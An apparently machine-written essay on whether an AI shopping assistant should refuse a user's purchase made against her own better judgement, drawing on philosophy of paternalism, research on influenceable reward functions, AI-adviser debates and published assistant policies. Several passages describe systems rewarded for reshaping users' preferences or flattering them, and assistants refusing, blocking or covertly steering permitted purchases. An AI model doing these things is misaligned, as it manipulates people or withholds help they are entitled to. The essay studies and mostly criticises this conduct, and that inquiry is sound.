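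Making a feed more gripping can benefit the user, up to a point, if the more gripping items are also more worthwhile. A platform needs other evidence to tell whether this is true of its feed. It could ask people after each session how happy they are with the time they spent, and see whether they rate long sessions higher or lower than short ones. It could also insert a break, so that people who were continuing only on impulse have a chance to leave and those who are still interested carry on.

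An assistant could make Maya pause by asking, "Shall I order it now?" That might be enough to stop her if she had been tapping through the shop without thinking. But she would say yes if she had changed her mind, and probably also if she were knowingly acting against her better judgement, because she would already have thought about stopping. The assistant therefore couldn't use her answer to tell a clear-eyed lapse from a change of mind.

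The model can't represent a lapse in which someone knowingly acts against their better judgement, because the reflective self can't leave while the impulsive self is engaged. The lapses it does describe resemble compulsion or inattention more than akrasia. When Maya akratically orders the coat, her reflective self is paying attention and could close the laptop.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the user could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as her "actual" ones. Because the model starts from this assumption, it can't give an assistant a reason to side with Maya's reflective self. Even if Maya thought her impulsive evenings were the best part of her week, the model would still assign them no value whenever her reflective self had lost interest.

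### Preferences that the assistant can change

The user in that model has fixed preferences, but real people's preferences change, and an assistant may be part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order her fast food.

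They add one element to the Markov decision process, a standard model in AI. In the ordinary version, a system in state $s$ takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$, and earns a reward $R(s, a, s')$. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. The reward becomes $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, so the same burger can be good by one $\theta$ and bad by another. The system's action can also change $\theta$:

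$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best according to every set of preferences $\theta$ the person could come to have. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, and believers rate each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings at each step, the total is zero after two conspiracy theories and positive from the third, so the system will convert him even though he was against it at the start.

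The natural response is to count a different Bob's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system has an even freer hand to change people, since earlier objections count for nothing |
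| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | It ignores any way the system could help people improve their values, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing |
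| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | It can still reward tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing | Often the system may do nothing |

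An assistant that counts only a person's initial evaluation can still have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, and he will come to hate being a poet. It will then keep him at it, because the original Derek would have approved.

Some of these objectives resemble the way companies already train AI. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is similar to final reward, which might help explain why chatbots flatter their users. They acknowledge that these comparisons rest on simplifications.

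An assistant that followed Alice's initial reward would refuse her fast food forever. One that aimed at her final satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health is easier than helping her eat well. She would end up content, but that outcome might have horrified her when she asked for help.

All this assumes that the designer knows every evaluation a person could have and exactly how each action would change it. Carroll and colleagues say this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty would remain even if the machine could read minds perfectly. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

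But Alice's preferences may not have changed. If she orders the burger while still thinking she should eat well, her request has changed but her evaluation hasn't. An assistant that treated each request as a report of her current evaluation would record a change that hadn't happened. So it has to determine whether she has lapsed before it can apply any of the eight objectives.

### Lang's Anchoring Problem

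In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang treats telling a lapse from a change of mind as the main difficulty for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and tries to bring the two closer together. It can "drop anchor" by holding to the values she started with, and risk missing a real change, or "chase the horizon" by following whatever she says now, and risk indulging her lapses. Lang calls choosing between these the Anchoring Problem.

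In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds him of his ideals, and he replies that they aren't his. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser's models may have been wrong from the start, the man may have changed his values, or he may still hold them and be denying it, through akrasia or because he doesn't know himself well. Saying he "never" held the value suggests a faulty model and saying he "no longer" does suggests a change, but someone making excuses can say either.

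Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other and both have to give reasons. The user has to explain why the adviser should believe his values have changed, but he doesn't have to defend the new ones. The more sudden, important and poorly explained the change, the more explanation the adviser can ask for. Feeling that he has betrayed his principles would suggest a lapse, while feeling estranged from his old ideal would suggest a real change. Lang warns that such signs can mislead, since Huck Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape slavery. If the conversation doesn't settle the question, the adviser should leave its models unchanged and wait for more evidence.

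Lang doesn't want the adviser to veto anything. The adviser puts pressure on the user only by refusing to revise its models without good reason. In Maya's case, the assistant can decide what to order separately from what to believe about her. It can buy the coat on Wednesday without letting one late purchase change its record that she is saving for a flat.

The akratic Maya is also easier to recognise than Lang's vegetarian, because she admits that she shouldn't buy the coat. The case is hard for an adviser if Maya instead persuades herself at 11.35 that the flat was never a serious plan.

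However, one of Lang's tests would probably misclassify Maya. He follows Agnes Callard, who thinks that akrasia arises only when a person's values contradict each other, not when they merely compete for the same time or money. On Callard's account, an akratic person endorses her dominant point of view but acts on a reason from a subordinate one. From a vegetarian's dominant point of view, for example, the taste of meat has no weight. Lang infers that an adviser can rule out akrasia when values merely compete. But the coat and the flat seem to compete only for money, and Maya gave the coat's warmth and beauty full weight before deciding against it. The test would count her as facing a hard choice or failing to weigh her reasons properly, although she has weighed them and reached a verdict. Lang could reply that thrift and splendour do contradict each other, but then it is hard to see which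 everyday temptations the test would exclude.

### Queloz's objections

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that truths about how to live don't form a tidy system, and he thinks this counts against personalising such advisers at all. Lang quotes his complaint that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang agrees that an adviser shouldn't make people's decisions for them, but thinks that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user.

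In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz then responded to co-reasoning. He argues that the user and the adviser may formally have equal standing, but the adviser never forgets anything. When they disagree about what the user really values, the adviser can always say, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The adviser may be wrong, but most people would find that hard to answer.

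In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) replies that it should be hard to answer. If thirty of your closest friends and relatives told you the same thing, or you found the pattern in your own diary, you ought to take it seriously.

He is right that the record is evidence, but it doesn't always bear on what is in dispute. Someone who gives up a value after ten years also has a ten-year record of holding it. A record of earlier disavowals would help the adviser more. If Maya has announced on six other nights that she no longer wants the flat, and taken it back each morning, tonight's announcement is probably a lapse. If she has never said it before, the 132 occasions show mainly that the flat used to matter to her.

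Queloz also worries about who controls the adviser. He thinks that preventing domination should come before helping people reach their ideals, that the public should be able to contest the standards advisers apply, and that some civic burdens shouldn't be personalised at all. Lang accepts the first point and, with some reservations, the second. He rejects the third because an adviser that pushed civic ideals on its user would no longer be personalised. He also says a properly built adviser would take in information only from its user, which would keep third parties out, though he admits it would be hard to check whether a company had built it that way. Control matters even when the choice is whether to buy a coat, because a shop would have a commercial reason to build an assistant that treated the urge to buy as a change of mind, while a savings bank would have a reason to build one that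 treated it as a lapse.

### How well can anyone predict a person's wishes?

Lang's adviser needs an accurate model of its user. Doctors have long relied on relatives for similar knowledge, asking them what a patient would want when she can't speak. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies that compared such guesses with patients' own answers about imagined illnesses. Relatives and other stand-ins were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already talked to them about treatment.

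Annette Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2024 Brian Earp and his colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own writing and records.

Language models can already imitate people's answers fairly well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and his colleagues gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than a thousand Americans. The models predicted each participant's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. People sometimes answer differently after two weeks, even when no temptation is involved.

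Newer systems also look for the patterns behind what people do. Danry's (2026) Mind Mapper learns them from how people talk while wearing a smartwatch for 6 to 12 days. It found, for example, that a wearer tended to prioritise buying immediately over long-term fit when an offer was scarce or about to end. Participants rated the patterns as 86 per cent accurate. That figure measures whether people recognised themselves, which they may do too readily, and not whether the patterns predicted what they did next. Even a correct pattern wouldn't show that a particular purchase was an example of it, because people who tend to buy in a hurry sometimes buy things they need.

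A better predictor wouldn't necessarily help with akrasia either. One trained on Maya's late-night purchases would predict that she will order the coat, while one trained on her Sunday conversations would predict that she will call the coat a mistake. Both predictions could be accurate, and a lapse is a case where both are true. Unlike Enoch's unconscious patient, Maya can also answer for herself.

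### What "I have changed my mind" is worth

Suppose it does ask, and Maya says that she has changed her mind. How far should it believe her? The following numbers are invented, to illustrate the reasoning. Imagine that when users like Maya ask for something they had planned not to buy, 70 per cent are lapsing and 30 per cent have really changed their minds. Of those who are lapsing, 40 per cent say "I have changed my mind", perhaps because they half believe it. Of those who really have, 80 per cent say so. For 100 users:

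| | Lapsing | Really changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I have changed my mind" | 28 | 24 |
| Don't say it | 42 | 6 |

The assistant hears the sentence from 52 people, of whom 28 are lapsing. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{lapse} \mid \text{says so}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.28}{0.52} \approx 54\%$$

A lapse is still slightly more likely than not. But if the assistant refused everyone who said the sentence, it would wrongly tell 24 people out of 52 that they still wanted something they had given up.

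Waiting until morning would give the assistant better evidence. Suppose that 90 per cent of those who changed their minds still want the purchase at nine the next day, but only 20 per cent of those who were lapsing do. Of the 52, about 22 who had changed their minds and 6 who had been lapsing would then repeat the request, so the chance of a lapse would fall to about 21 per cent. But the assistant wouldn't have this evidence until Thursday morning, and the coat may have sold out by then.

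The sentence "I have changed my mind" would also become weaker evidence if it always got the order through, because people who were lapsing would learn to say it too. Once 80 per cent of them said it, it would no longer distinguish them from people who had changed their minds, and the chance of a lapse would go back up to 70 per cent.

A real company would also struggle to learn how many of its users were lapsing, because it would need cases where it already knew whether someone had lapsed. It could ask people a week later whether they regretted buying, but regret is a poor sign of a lapse. It would have to make an assumption about which answers to trust, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

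Even if the numbers are accurate, a 54 per cent chance that someone is lapsing doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Suppose stopping a lapse does good $g$ and overruling a real change of mind does harm $h$. Refusing all 52 people does more good than harm only if $28g > 24h$, so $g$ must be more than six-sevenths of $h$. That is more plausible when someone wants to bet on a horse than when they want to buy a coat. The calculation also assigns no harm to refusing the 28 who are lapsing, although they too have told the assistant what to do with their own money.

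## Is refusing to help a form of interference?

Refusing Maya's order would be easier to defend if it took nothing from her. Most standard examples of paternalism involve force or the threat of it. Mill's official seizes the man at the bridge, and the state fines drivers who don't wear seat belts. Maya's assistant would only decline to place an order, and she could buy the coat herself on the shop's website in about two minutes.

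### Whose keys?

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) compares two ways of keeping a friend away from a concert. Fatima loves loud music, and her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs at shows. She ignores the warning. In one version, her friend Rob hides her car keys. In the other, she can get to the concert only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys.

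Rob plainly interferes with Fatima when he hides her keys. He doesn't seem to interfere with her when he hides his own keys to stop her borrowing his car, since she has no claim to borrow it. Yet many people would call both acts paternalistic.

If Maya's assistant declines to place the order, it withholds its own help, as Rob withholds his car. If it deletes her card details from the shop's website or locks her banking app, it obstructs her own means of buying, which is like hiding her keys.

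A defender of refusal can say that a friend who won't drive you to a casino hasn't stopped you from gambling. Maya bought her own clothes before she had an assistant, and a refusal only puts her back in that position. If declining to help were interference, you would interfere with a stranger whenever you turned down his request for a favour.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a model of freedom that helps to test this argument. A person can choose among resources $x$, which may include an AI system. She has characteristics $c$, such as good eyesight, and lives in a society with conditions $s$. By using her resources in some way $f$, she reaches a combination of "functionings", which are things she does or is, such as being warm. Her freedom $Q$ is the set of all the combinations she could reach:

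$$Q = \{\, f(x; s, c) : x \in \mathcal{X},\ f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ contains the resources open to her and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the ways she can use them. If the assistant refuses, Maya can still get the coat through the shop's website, so her freedom in this sense stays the same. But if she is blind and the website doesn't work with her screen reader, the same refusal leaves her unable to get the coat.

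The model represents only whether Maya can get the coat, so a refusal that delayed her by two hours would count the same as one that delayed her by two minutes. It also can't explain why it is paternalistic for Rob to hide his own keys when Fatima could have taken a bus.

### Shiffrin on omissions

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) defines paternalism without requiring any loss of freedom. On her definition, which Groll quotes, one person treats another paternalistically, by acting or by failing to act, when four things are true:

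1. She aims to affect the other person or what that person may properly control.
2. She substitutes her own judgement or agency for the other person's.
3. What she does concerns the other person's own interests, or matters that are properly for that person to control.
4. She does it because she regards her own judgement or agency as in some respect better.

So a refusal can be paternalistic even if Maya has the coat ten minutes later, depending on why the assistant refuses. Shiffrin was writing about courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. She argued that a court may do this, which people often call paternalistic, because it doesn't want to help with exploitation. Similarly, a friend who won't lend Maya money for a fur coat because he hates the fur trade isn't treating her paternalistically.

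Refusing the akratic Maya meets the definition even though the assistant agrees with her judgement about the coat, because the definition covers agency as well as judgement. The assistant would be using its own steadiness in place of hers. The philosopher Jonathan Quong has objected that people who step in because someone lacks willpower needn't think they have more of it themselves. Cholbi replies that they still think they are better placed to bring about what that person has chosen. That describes the assistant well, since it has no use for a coat and so isn't tempted by one.

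Cholbi also sees no moral difference between controlling someone by doing something and controlling her by not doing it. A person who keeps quiet for someone else's good has worked out what she will do as a result, just as a person who speaks up has. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives a reason to distinguish acting from not acting, at least for governments. A liberal government has to leave people free to do many things that it may not do itself, which would make no sense if failing to stop something were the same as doing it.

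Both can be right. The assistant may refuse to help Maya from the same motive that would lead it to lock her banking app, and still take much less from her by refusing than it would by locking the app.

Groll thinks that refusals like Rob's also violate a right. In his view, other people need a competent adult's authorisation to act solely or mainly for her good, while she needs no one's. Rob lacks Fatima's authorisation in both versions, so he wrongs her even when he hides his own keys. This view seems to rule out surprise parties and presents, but Groll answers that we normally presume people have implicitly authorised those, and that we ought to hesitate if we learned they hadn't.

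On this account, the assistant needs Maya's authorisation to refuse. She told it about the flat on Sunday, presumably so that it would keep the flat in mind. That seems enough to authorise a reminder, but hardly a refusal that she objects to at the time.

It is odd, though, that Rob is free to keep his keys because he wants an early night but wrongs Fatima if he keeps them because he is worried about her, since she is stuck at home either way. Perhaps his concern insults her, as many writers on paternalism would say. But being insulted is different from being denied something she had a claim to, and Groll gives no reason to think she has a claim to the car. If Maya has a claim to her assistant's help, it probably comes from what its makers offered her.

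### Four human helpers

A friend with a car hasn't agreed to drive Maya anywhere. If he won't take her to the shops because she told him she was saving, she can take the bus, and she can refuse him a cigarette next week. They know each other well enough to argue about it. Most people accept a good deal of this from their friends.

A sober stranger who tells a bartender "I really shouldn't, but I'll have another" expects to be served, and would think it presumptuous of the bartender to refuse for the sake of his liver. He could go to the bar next door, so the refusal would be only a small inconvenience, but the bartender would still have denied him the drink he wanted. It's different if he can hardly stand, because his choice is then barely voluntary and he may be about to drive.

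A client pays a financial adviser for his judgement, so he would fail her if he said nothing while she made a bad decision. Suppose he also handles her account, and she tells him to sell despite his warning. He should either sell or tell her at once that he won't, so that she can sell some other way before the price moves. If he holds back the order without telling her because he expects her to regret it, he is misusing the access she gave him.

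Suppose a carer manages the money of a woman who is of sound mind but can't leave her house. She asks him to buy cigarettes, though she says she knows she ought to give up, and he refuses. A friend might refuse too, but she has no cash and no way to reach a shop, and she may not want to quarrel with the man who gets her out of bed in the morning. The carer's refusal therefore stops her from smoking as effectively as taking the cigarettes out of her hand would.

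Whether a refusal breaks a commitment depends on what the helper has agreed to do. Whether the person can get around the refusal depends on who controls the means to carry out her choice, how hard it is to go elsewhere, and how much she needs the helper for other things.

An AI that only gives advice is in the friend's position or an even weaker one. If Maya asks a chatbot whether to buy the coat and it says no, she loses nothing she had before. An assistant that can pay with her card is more like the adviser. Its makers offered her an assistant that places orders, so she has a stronger claim to its help than Fatima has to Rob's car. Her claim is weaker if they told her from the start that it might hold back purchases she called a mistake.

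An assistant that holds all of Maya's accounts can end up in the carer's position without anyone intending it. In the first month, she can get round a refusal by typing in her card number. By the third year, the assistant has replaced her cards, changed her passwords and closed an old shop login, and getting round the same refusal takes an evening. If many people use the same assistant, or rival assistants follow the same rule, users who are refused may be unable to get help elsewhere. Designers could prevent much of this by keeping a way for users to pay directly and having the assistant mention it whenever it refuses.

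### What each response takes from her

The assistant has more options than ordering and refusing.

| Response | What it takes from Maya | If she is lapsing | If she is mistaken | If she has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order without comment | Nothing she asked for | Helps her do what she thinks she shouldn't | Buys a coat she can't return | Suits her |
| Make one remark, then order | A few seconds | Brings the flat to mind, perhaps too late | Too late if the sale is final and she learns it as the order goes in | Mildly annoying |
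| Ask a question and wait for the answer | A little time and some privacy | Gives her a moment to stop | Suits her if the question mentions the returns policy | Lets her say so |
| Wait until morning | The coat tonight, and perhaps altogether | Gives the temptation time to pass | Takes far longer than telling her | Delays something she wants |
| Refuse openly | The assistant's help | Protects her plan against her instruction | Unnecessary once she knows | Holds her to a plan she has dropped |
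| Block other routes too | Control of her own money | Stops her completely | Unnecessary once she knows | Leaves her stuck |
| Steer her covertly | The chance to object | May work, but she can't tell that anyone has stepped in | Hides the fact she needed | Works against her without her knowledge |

A remark would help the mistaken Maya more if the assistant paused long enough for her to read it, which would in effect make the remark a question. A question is also the only response in the table that is useful in all three cases and leaves the order up to her. It works less well on the akratic Maya because she can answer "yes" at once.

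A delay is a bigger obstacle than a question, because she has to wait overnight rather than just read a sentence. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, call such obstacles "positive friction" and criticize designers for treating every obstacle as a fault. Amazon's one-click ordering, for instance, removes the pauses when shoppers might reconsider. Chen and Schmidt distinguish friction that helps people resist an impulse, such as a waiting period, from friction that interrupts a habit, such as a box asking whether you really want to quit a program.

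A box may be enough if Maya is shopping on autopilot, but if she is acting akratically, she needs time away from the coat. However, Chen and Schmidt say that the first kind of friction suits people with a clear goal and a real wish to change, so their model doesn't justify imposing a delay on somebody who has dropped her goal. They classify examples and don't measure how many regretted purchases a delay prevents or how long the delay has to be.

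Covert steering is wrong because Maya can't object to what she doesn't know about, even though it can look gentler than refusal. The assistant might list the ugliest coats first, or load the shop's photographs slowly after eleven, and she would still have every option. If the assistant refuses openly, she can argue with it, correct it if she really has changed her mind, or find another assistant.

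### What silent obedience might cost

Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, thinks that obedience of this kind, such as placing Maya's order without comment, does hidden harm to the person obeyed. She draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched children playing marbles. He found that children who helped to make the rules kept to them better than those who thought other people imposed them. He also thought that authority is bad for whoever holds it. A parent who can give orders without explaining them has no need to check an impulse against a reason, and so gets worse at governing herself.

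Rini argues that chatbots tempt adults into the same position. They talk as if they understood reasons, but they are built to go along with what people tell them. After years of giving them orders, a person may find it harder to hold herself to anything. Rini proposes that users protect their self-control by treating chatbots as if they could think for themselves, which means asking for their opinions, inviting disagreement and answering their arguments. She doesn't believe the chatbots of her day had minds.

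If Rini is right, an assistant that always obeys Maya's akratic requests would gradually make her more akratic. But the argument relies on an analogy with parents, and Rini offers no study of people who use chatbots. Adults have long ordered things from catalogues and vending machines without obvious damage to their characters. Rini could answer that a chatbot, unlike a vending machine, sounds like a person taking orders.

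Her argument doesn't support a flat refusal either. She points out that when chatbots refused a request, they tended to say they couldn't do it, when in fact their makers had forbidden it. That gives the user nothing to argue with. On Rini's account, an assistant would help Maya by saying that the coat looks like a bad idea, explaining why, and listening to her answer.

### Nudges and reminders

A nudge, roughly, changes what people do without changing what they can do. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, separates educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as enrolling people in a savings plan unless they opt out. He argues that some nudging is unavoidable because every website has a design. He also thinks educative nudges can promote autonomy and might overcome present bias.

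A timely reminder seems a good example. At 11.40 pm Maya is looking at photographs of a coat, with nothing to remind her of the flat. If the assistant says "You told me on Sunday that you were saving for a flat", she learns nothing new, but she is reminded of the flat while she can still act on it. The reminder appeals to her own aim and leaves the decision with her. It may be all the help she needs if she is able to resist but isn't using that ability.

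Even so, the assistant chooses what to remind her of. It could just as truthfully say, "You told me last week that you were cold on the way to work." An assistant that repeats only the thrifty things she has said is using her own words to push her toward saving money.

Koralus accepts that people face too many choices to do without defaults, but he objects to nudging on the scale that AI makes possible. A warning on a cigarette packet is the same for everyone, so smokers can discuss it and complain about it. If an AI system shows one user a picture of a flat and tells another what her sister spends on clothes, neither knows about the other's nudge, and the public can't easily hold anyone to account. An AI system could also nudge people in every part of their lives. They would then have fewer chances to find out for themselves what works, and might come to judge their choices by the system's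 standards.

He also cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had only a small effect on people with poor self-control and a larger effect on other people, who disliked them. If warnings about late-night shopping work the same way, they will mostly bother customers who don't need them.

Koralus mentions that some researchers find no remaining evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' preference for positive results. If they are right, ordinary nudges are both less useful and less worrying, and his concern depends on AI making them stronger. He also asks who would buy a private assistant that confronted them with unpleasant warnings. Some people would, judging by the savers who locked up their own money and the users who asked a browser extension to close Facebook.

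Koralus wants AI systems to ask questions, as a good philosophy tutor does, instead of nudging people. A tutor makes sure a student has faced the main difficulties and then lets her reach her own view. In his view, a judgement is properly yours if it would survive the questions you could reasonably be expected to consider. He describes someone in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a restaurant, and would still choose them after thinking it over. If the delivery app shows him a large sign about today's most popular dish, he may order that for fear of missing out, a reason he wouldn't stand by.

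Good questions could help Maya if she were mistaken, or if she had talked herself into buying the coat on flimsy grounds. But if she were akratic, her judgement would already pass the test. However many questions the assistant asked, she would still think she shouldn't buy the coat, and she might order it anyway.

### When the adviser is very persuasive

Letting an assistant argue back is risky if it argues too well. Rini admits that companies will build chatbots to influence people. She compares them to car salesmen, whom we can listen to without believing, and trusts that bad motives will come out if users keep demanding reasons. That trust is harder to keep if the chatbot wins every argument. AI can already change firmly held views. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with an AI system lastingly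 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Koralus cites this as an early sign that AI can change people's views while supporting their autonomy.

An assistant that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk Maya out of buying a coat, or into buying two if a shop controls it.

It is hard to say exactly when such advice stops leaving the choice with her. We can't define manipulation as changing what someone wants, because a plain fact can do that. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which is mainly about much more capable future systems, considers several ways to draw the line and finds none that would work for those systems. It also suggests that people tend to say "counsel" when they like the influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

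One attempt to distinguish counsel from manipulation compares what a person ends up wanting with what she would conclude on her own, given unlimited time to reflect. Influence that moves her towards that conclusion is counsel, and influence that moves her away from it is manipulation. If Maya would conclude that she should leave the coat, then forty messages at midnight about her late father's thrift would count as counsel, because the test considers only where she ends up.

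How someone offers reasons also matters. Cholbi takes up George Tsai's point that someone can offer good reasons and still fail to respect the person he offers them to. He may overwhelm her with reasons while pressing her to decide quickly, or choose a moment when she can't think them through. An assistant that knows when Maya is tired and which arguments have worked on her before could do this far more effectively than a friend could.

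Another approach is for the AI to give people information without aiming at any particular decision. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* rejects this for a system that has to teach people difficult new truths, because a good teacher must care whether they understand, and what people believe affects what they want. In the simpler case of buying a coat, the assistant can make sure Maya understands the returns policy without trying to get her to buy or not to buy.

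A reminder about the flat is harder to keep neutral, because it is meant to help her stop. But the assistant can still give it once, in the same few words however likely she is to give in, and accept her answer. If she replies "I know, order it" and the assistant looks for a more persuasive argument, it has stopped advising her. It may do this without ever refusing the order, and she may believe that she changed her own mind.

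## What do today's AI assistants do when users act against their own judgement?

Whether Maya's assistant places the order, argues with her or refuses depends largely on how its developer trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long descriptions of the behaviour they want. Anthropic released a constitution of about eighty pages for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec since May 2024. Both companies revise these documents, so what follows describes that version of the constitution and the Model Spec as it stood at the end of 2025.

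### The written rules

When someone asks for help with a lawful activity that is dangerous only to herself, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and generally to lean towards autonomy. Buying a coat is much safer than most of what this rule covers, so the rule seems to favour ordering it. OpenAI reaches a similar result by telling its assistant to mention its concern briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then leave the decision to her. Both companies have separate, stricter rules about suicide and self-harm.

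Neither company wants its assistant to preach. Anthropic lists moralising when nobody asked among the faults of an over-cautious assistant, and OpenAI wrote in its first Model Spec that refusals should never be preachy. A lecture on thrift would be especially pointless for the akratic Maya, because she has already told herself the same thing.

Both companies also ask their assistants to look beyond the current request. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI tells its assistant to assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that users want to learn, improve themselves and find out the truth. It also tells the assistant to support people's ties to others and not to encourage emotional reliance on itself. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse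 it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve.

These rules rest on different grounds:

| Rule | What it appeals to |
|---|---|
| Lean towards autonomy when only the user is at risk (Anthropic) | Her actual choice |
| Mention a conflict with her broader goals, then let her decide (OpenAI) | Her goals for the remark, her actual choice for the outcome |
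| Accept reliance that she would endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | Hypothetical endorsement |
| Presume that she wants to learn and improve (OpenAI) | Goals the company attributes to her |
| Give weight to her long-term flourishing (Anthropic) | Her good, which she may or may not endorse |

Suppose Maya is also learning Spanish, and has told the assistant that she wants to write her own homework. Late one night she asks it to write her essay and says she knows she should do it herself. Claude should write the essay if it goes by her actual choice, but hesitate if it goes by what she would endorse on reflection, which she has just told it. Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh the two. According to *Positive Alignment*, the constitution relies on reasoning about ethics more than on prohibitions, so leaving this open isn't an oversight, but a reader can't tell from the constitution what Claude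 will do.

OpenAI's rules are easier to apply. The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. That ranking can't settle a conflict between Maya's instructions on Sunday and on Wednesday, because both have the same rank. When instructions of equal rank conflict, OpenAI lets the later one supersede the earlier one. This rule treats a lapse exactly like a change of mind.

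### A week of conversations with Claude

Companies write rules for how they hope their assistants will behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens in practice, using 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models read the conversations so that no researcher looked at an individual user's. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard for a scale that short.

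They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit her values. They define values as deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. A conversation disempowers her to the extent that it moves her towards any of these three conditions.

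On this definition, an assistant that ordered the coat might disempower the akratic Maya, because the definition includes actions that others take on a person's behalf and Maya thinks this one goes against what she cares about. But someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For actions, they rated how far users handed over decisions that involved their values. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and leaving many decisions across one's life to the AI counts as severe. Maya makes the decision herself and leaves only the ordering to the assistant, so her conversation would probably get a low rating even if the order did disempower her.

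Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, gives these approximate frequencies:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most affected. About 8 per cent of them showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software.

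### Asking Claude for a ruling

In one recurring pattern, people asked Claude whether their habits, including their spending, drug use, gaming and dating, were okay or whether they were doing the right thing. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do and prescribed rigid routines, without directing them back to what they cared about. Users often replied "you're right" or "I'll do it", and adopted its standards as their own. Sharma and colleagues rate this pattern as moderate.

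These people are asking Claude for a judgement rather than acting against their own, which could cause trouble later. Suppose Maya had asked her assistant whether she spent too much, and it had given her the rule against late-night shopping. When she says on Wednesday that she shouldn't buy the coat, she may be stating a view she has made her own or reciting a rule she never examined. If the assistant then refused, out of respect for her judgement, to help her buy it, it might be enforcing its own judgement instead.

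Anthropic stresses that users ask for these rulings. Claude mostly went along with people who were giving up their authority, and seldom pushed them to do so. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may want to defer, and they don't regard deference as disempowering in itself. A person can sensibly follow a dietitian's orders, for example. Sharma and colleagues object when deference leads people away from their own values, and a single conversation rarely shows whether that has happened.

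### What users' ratings show about regret

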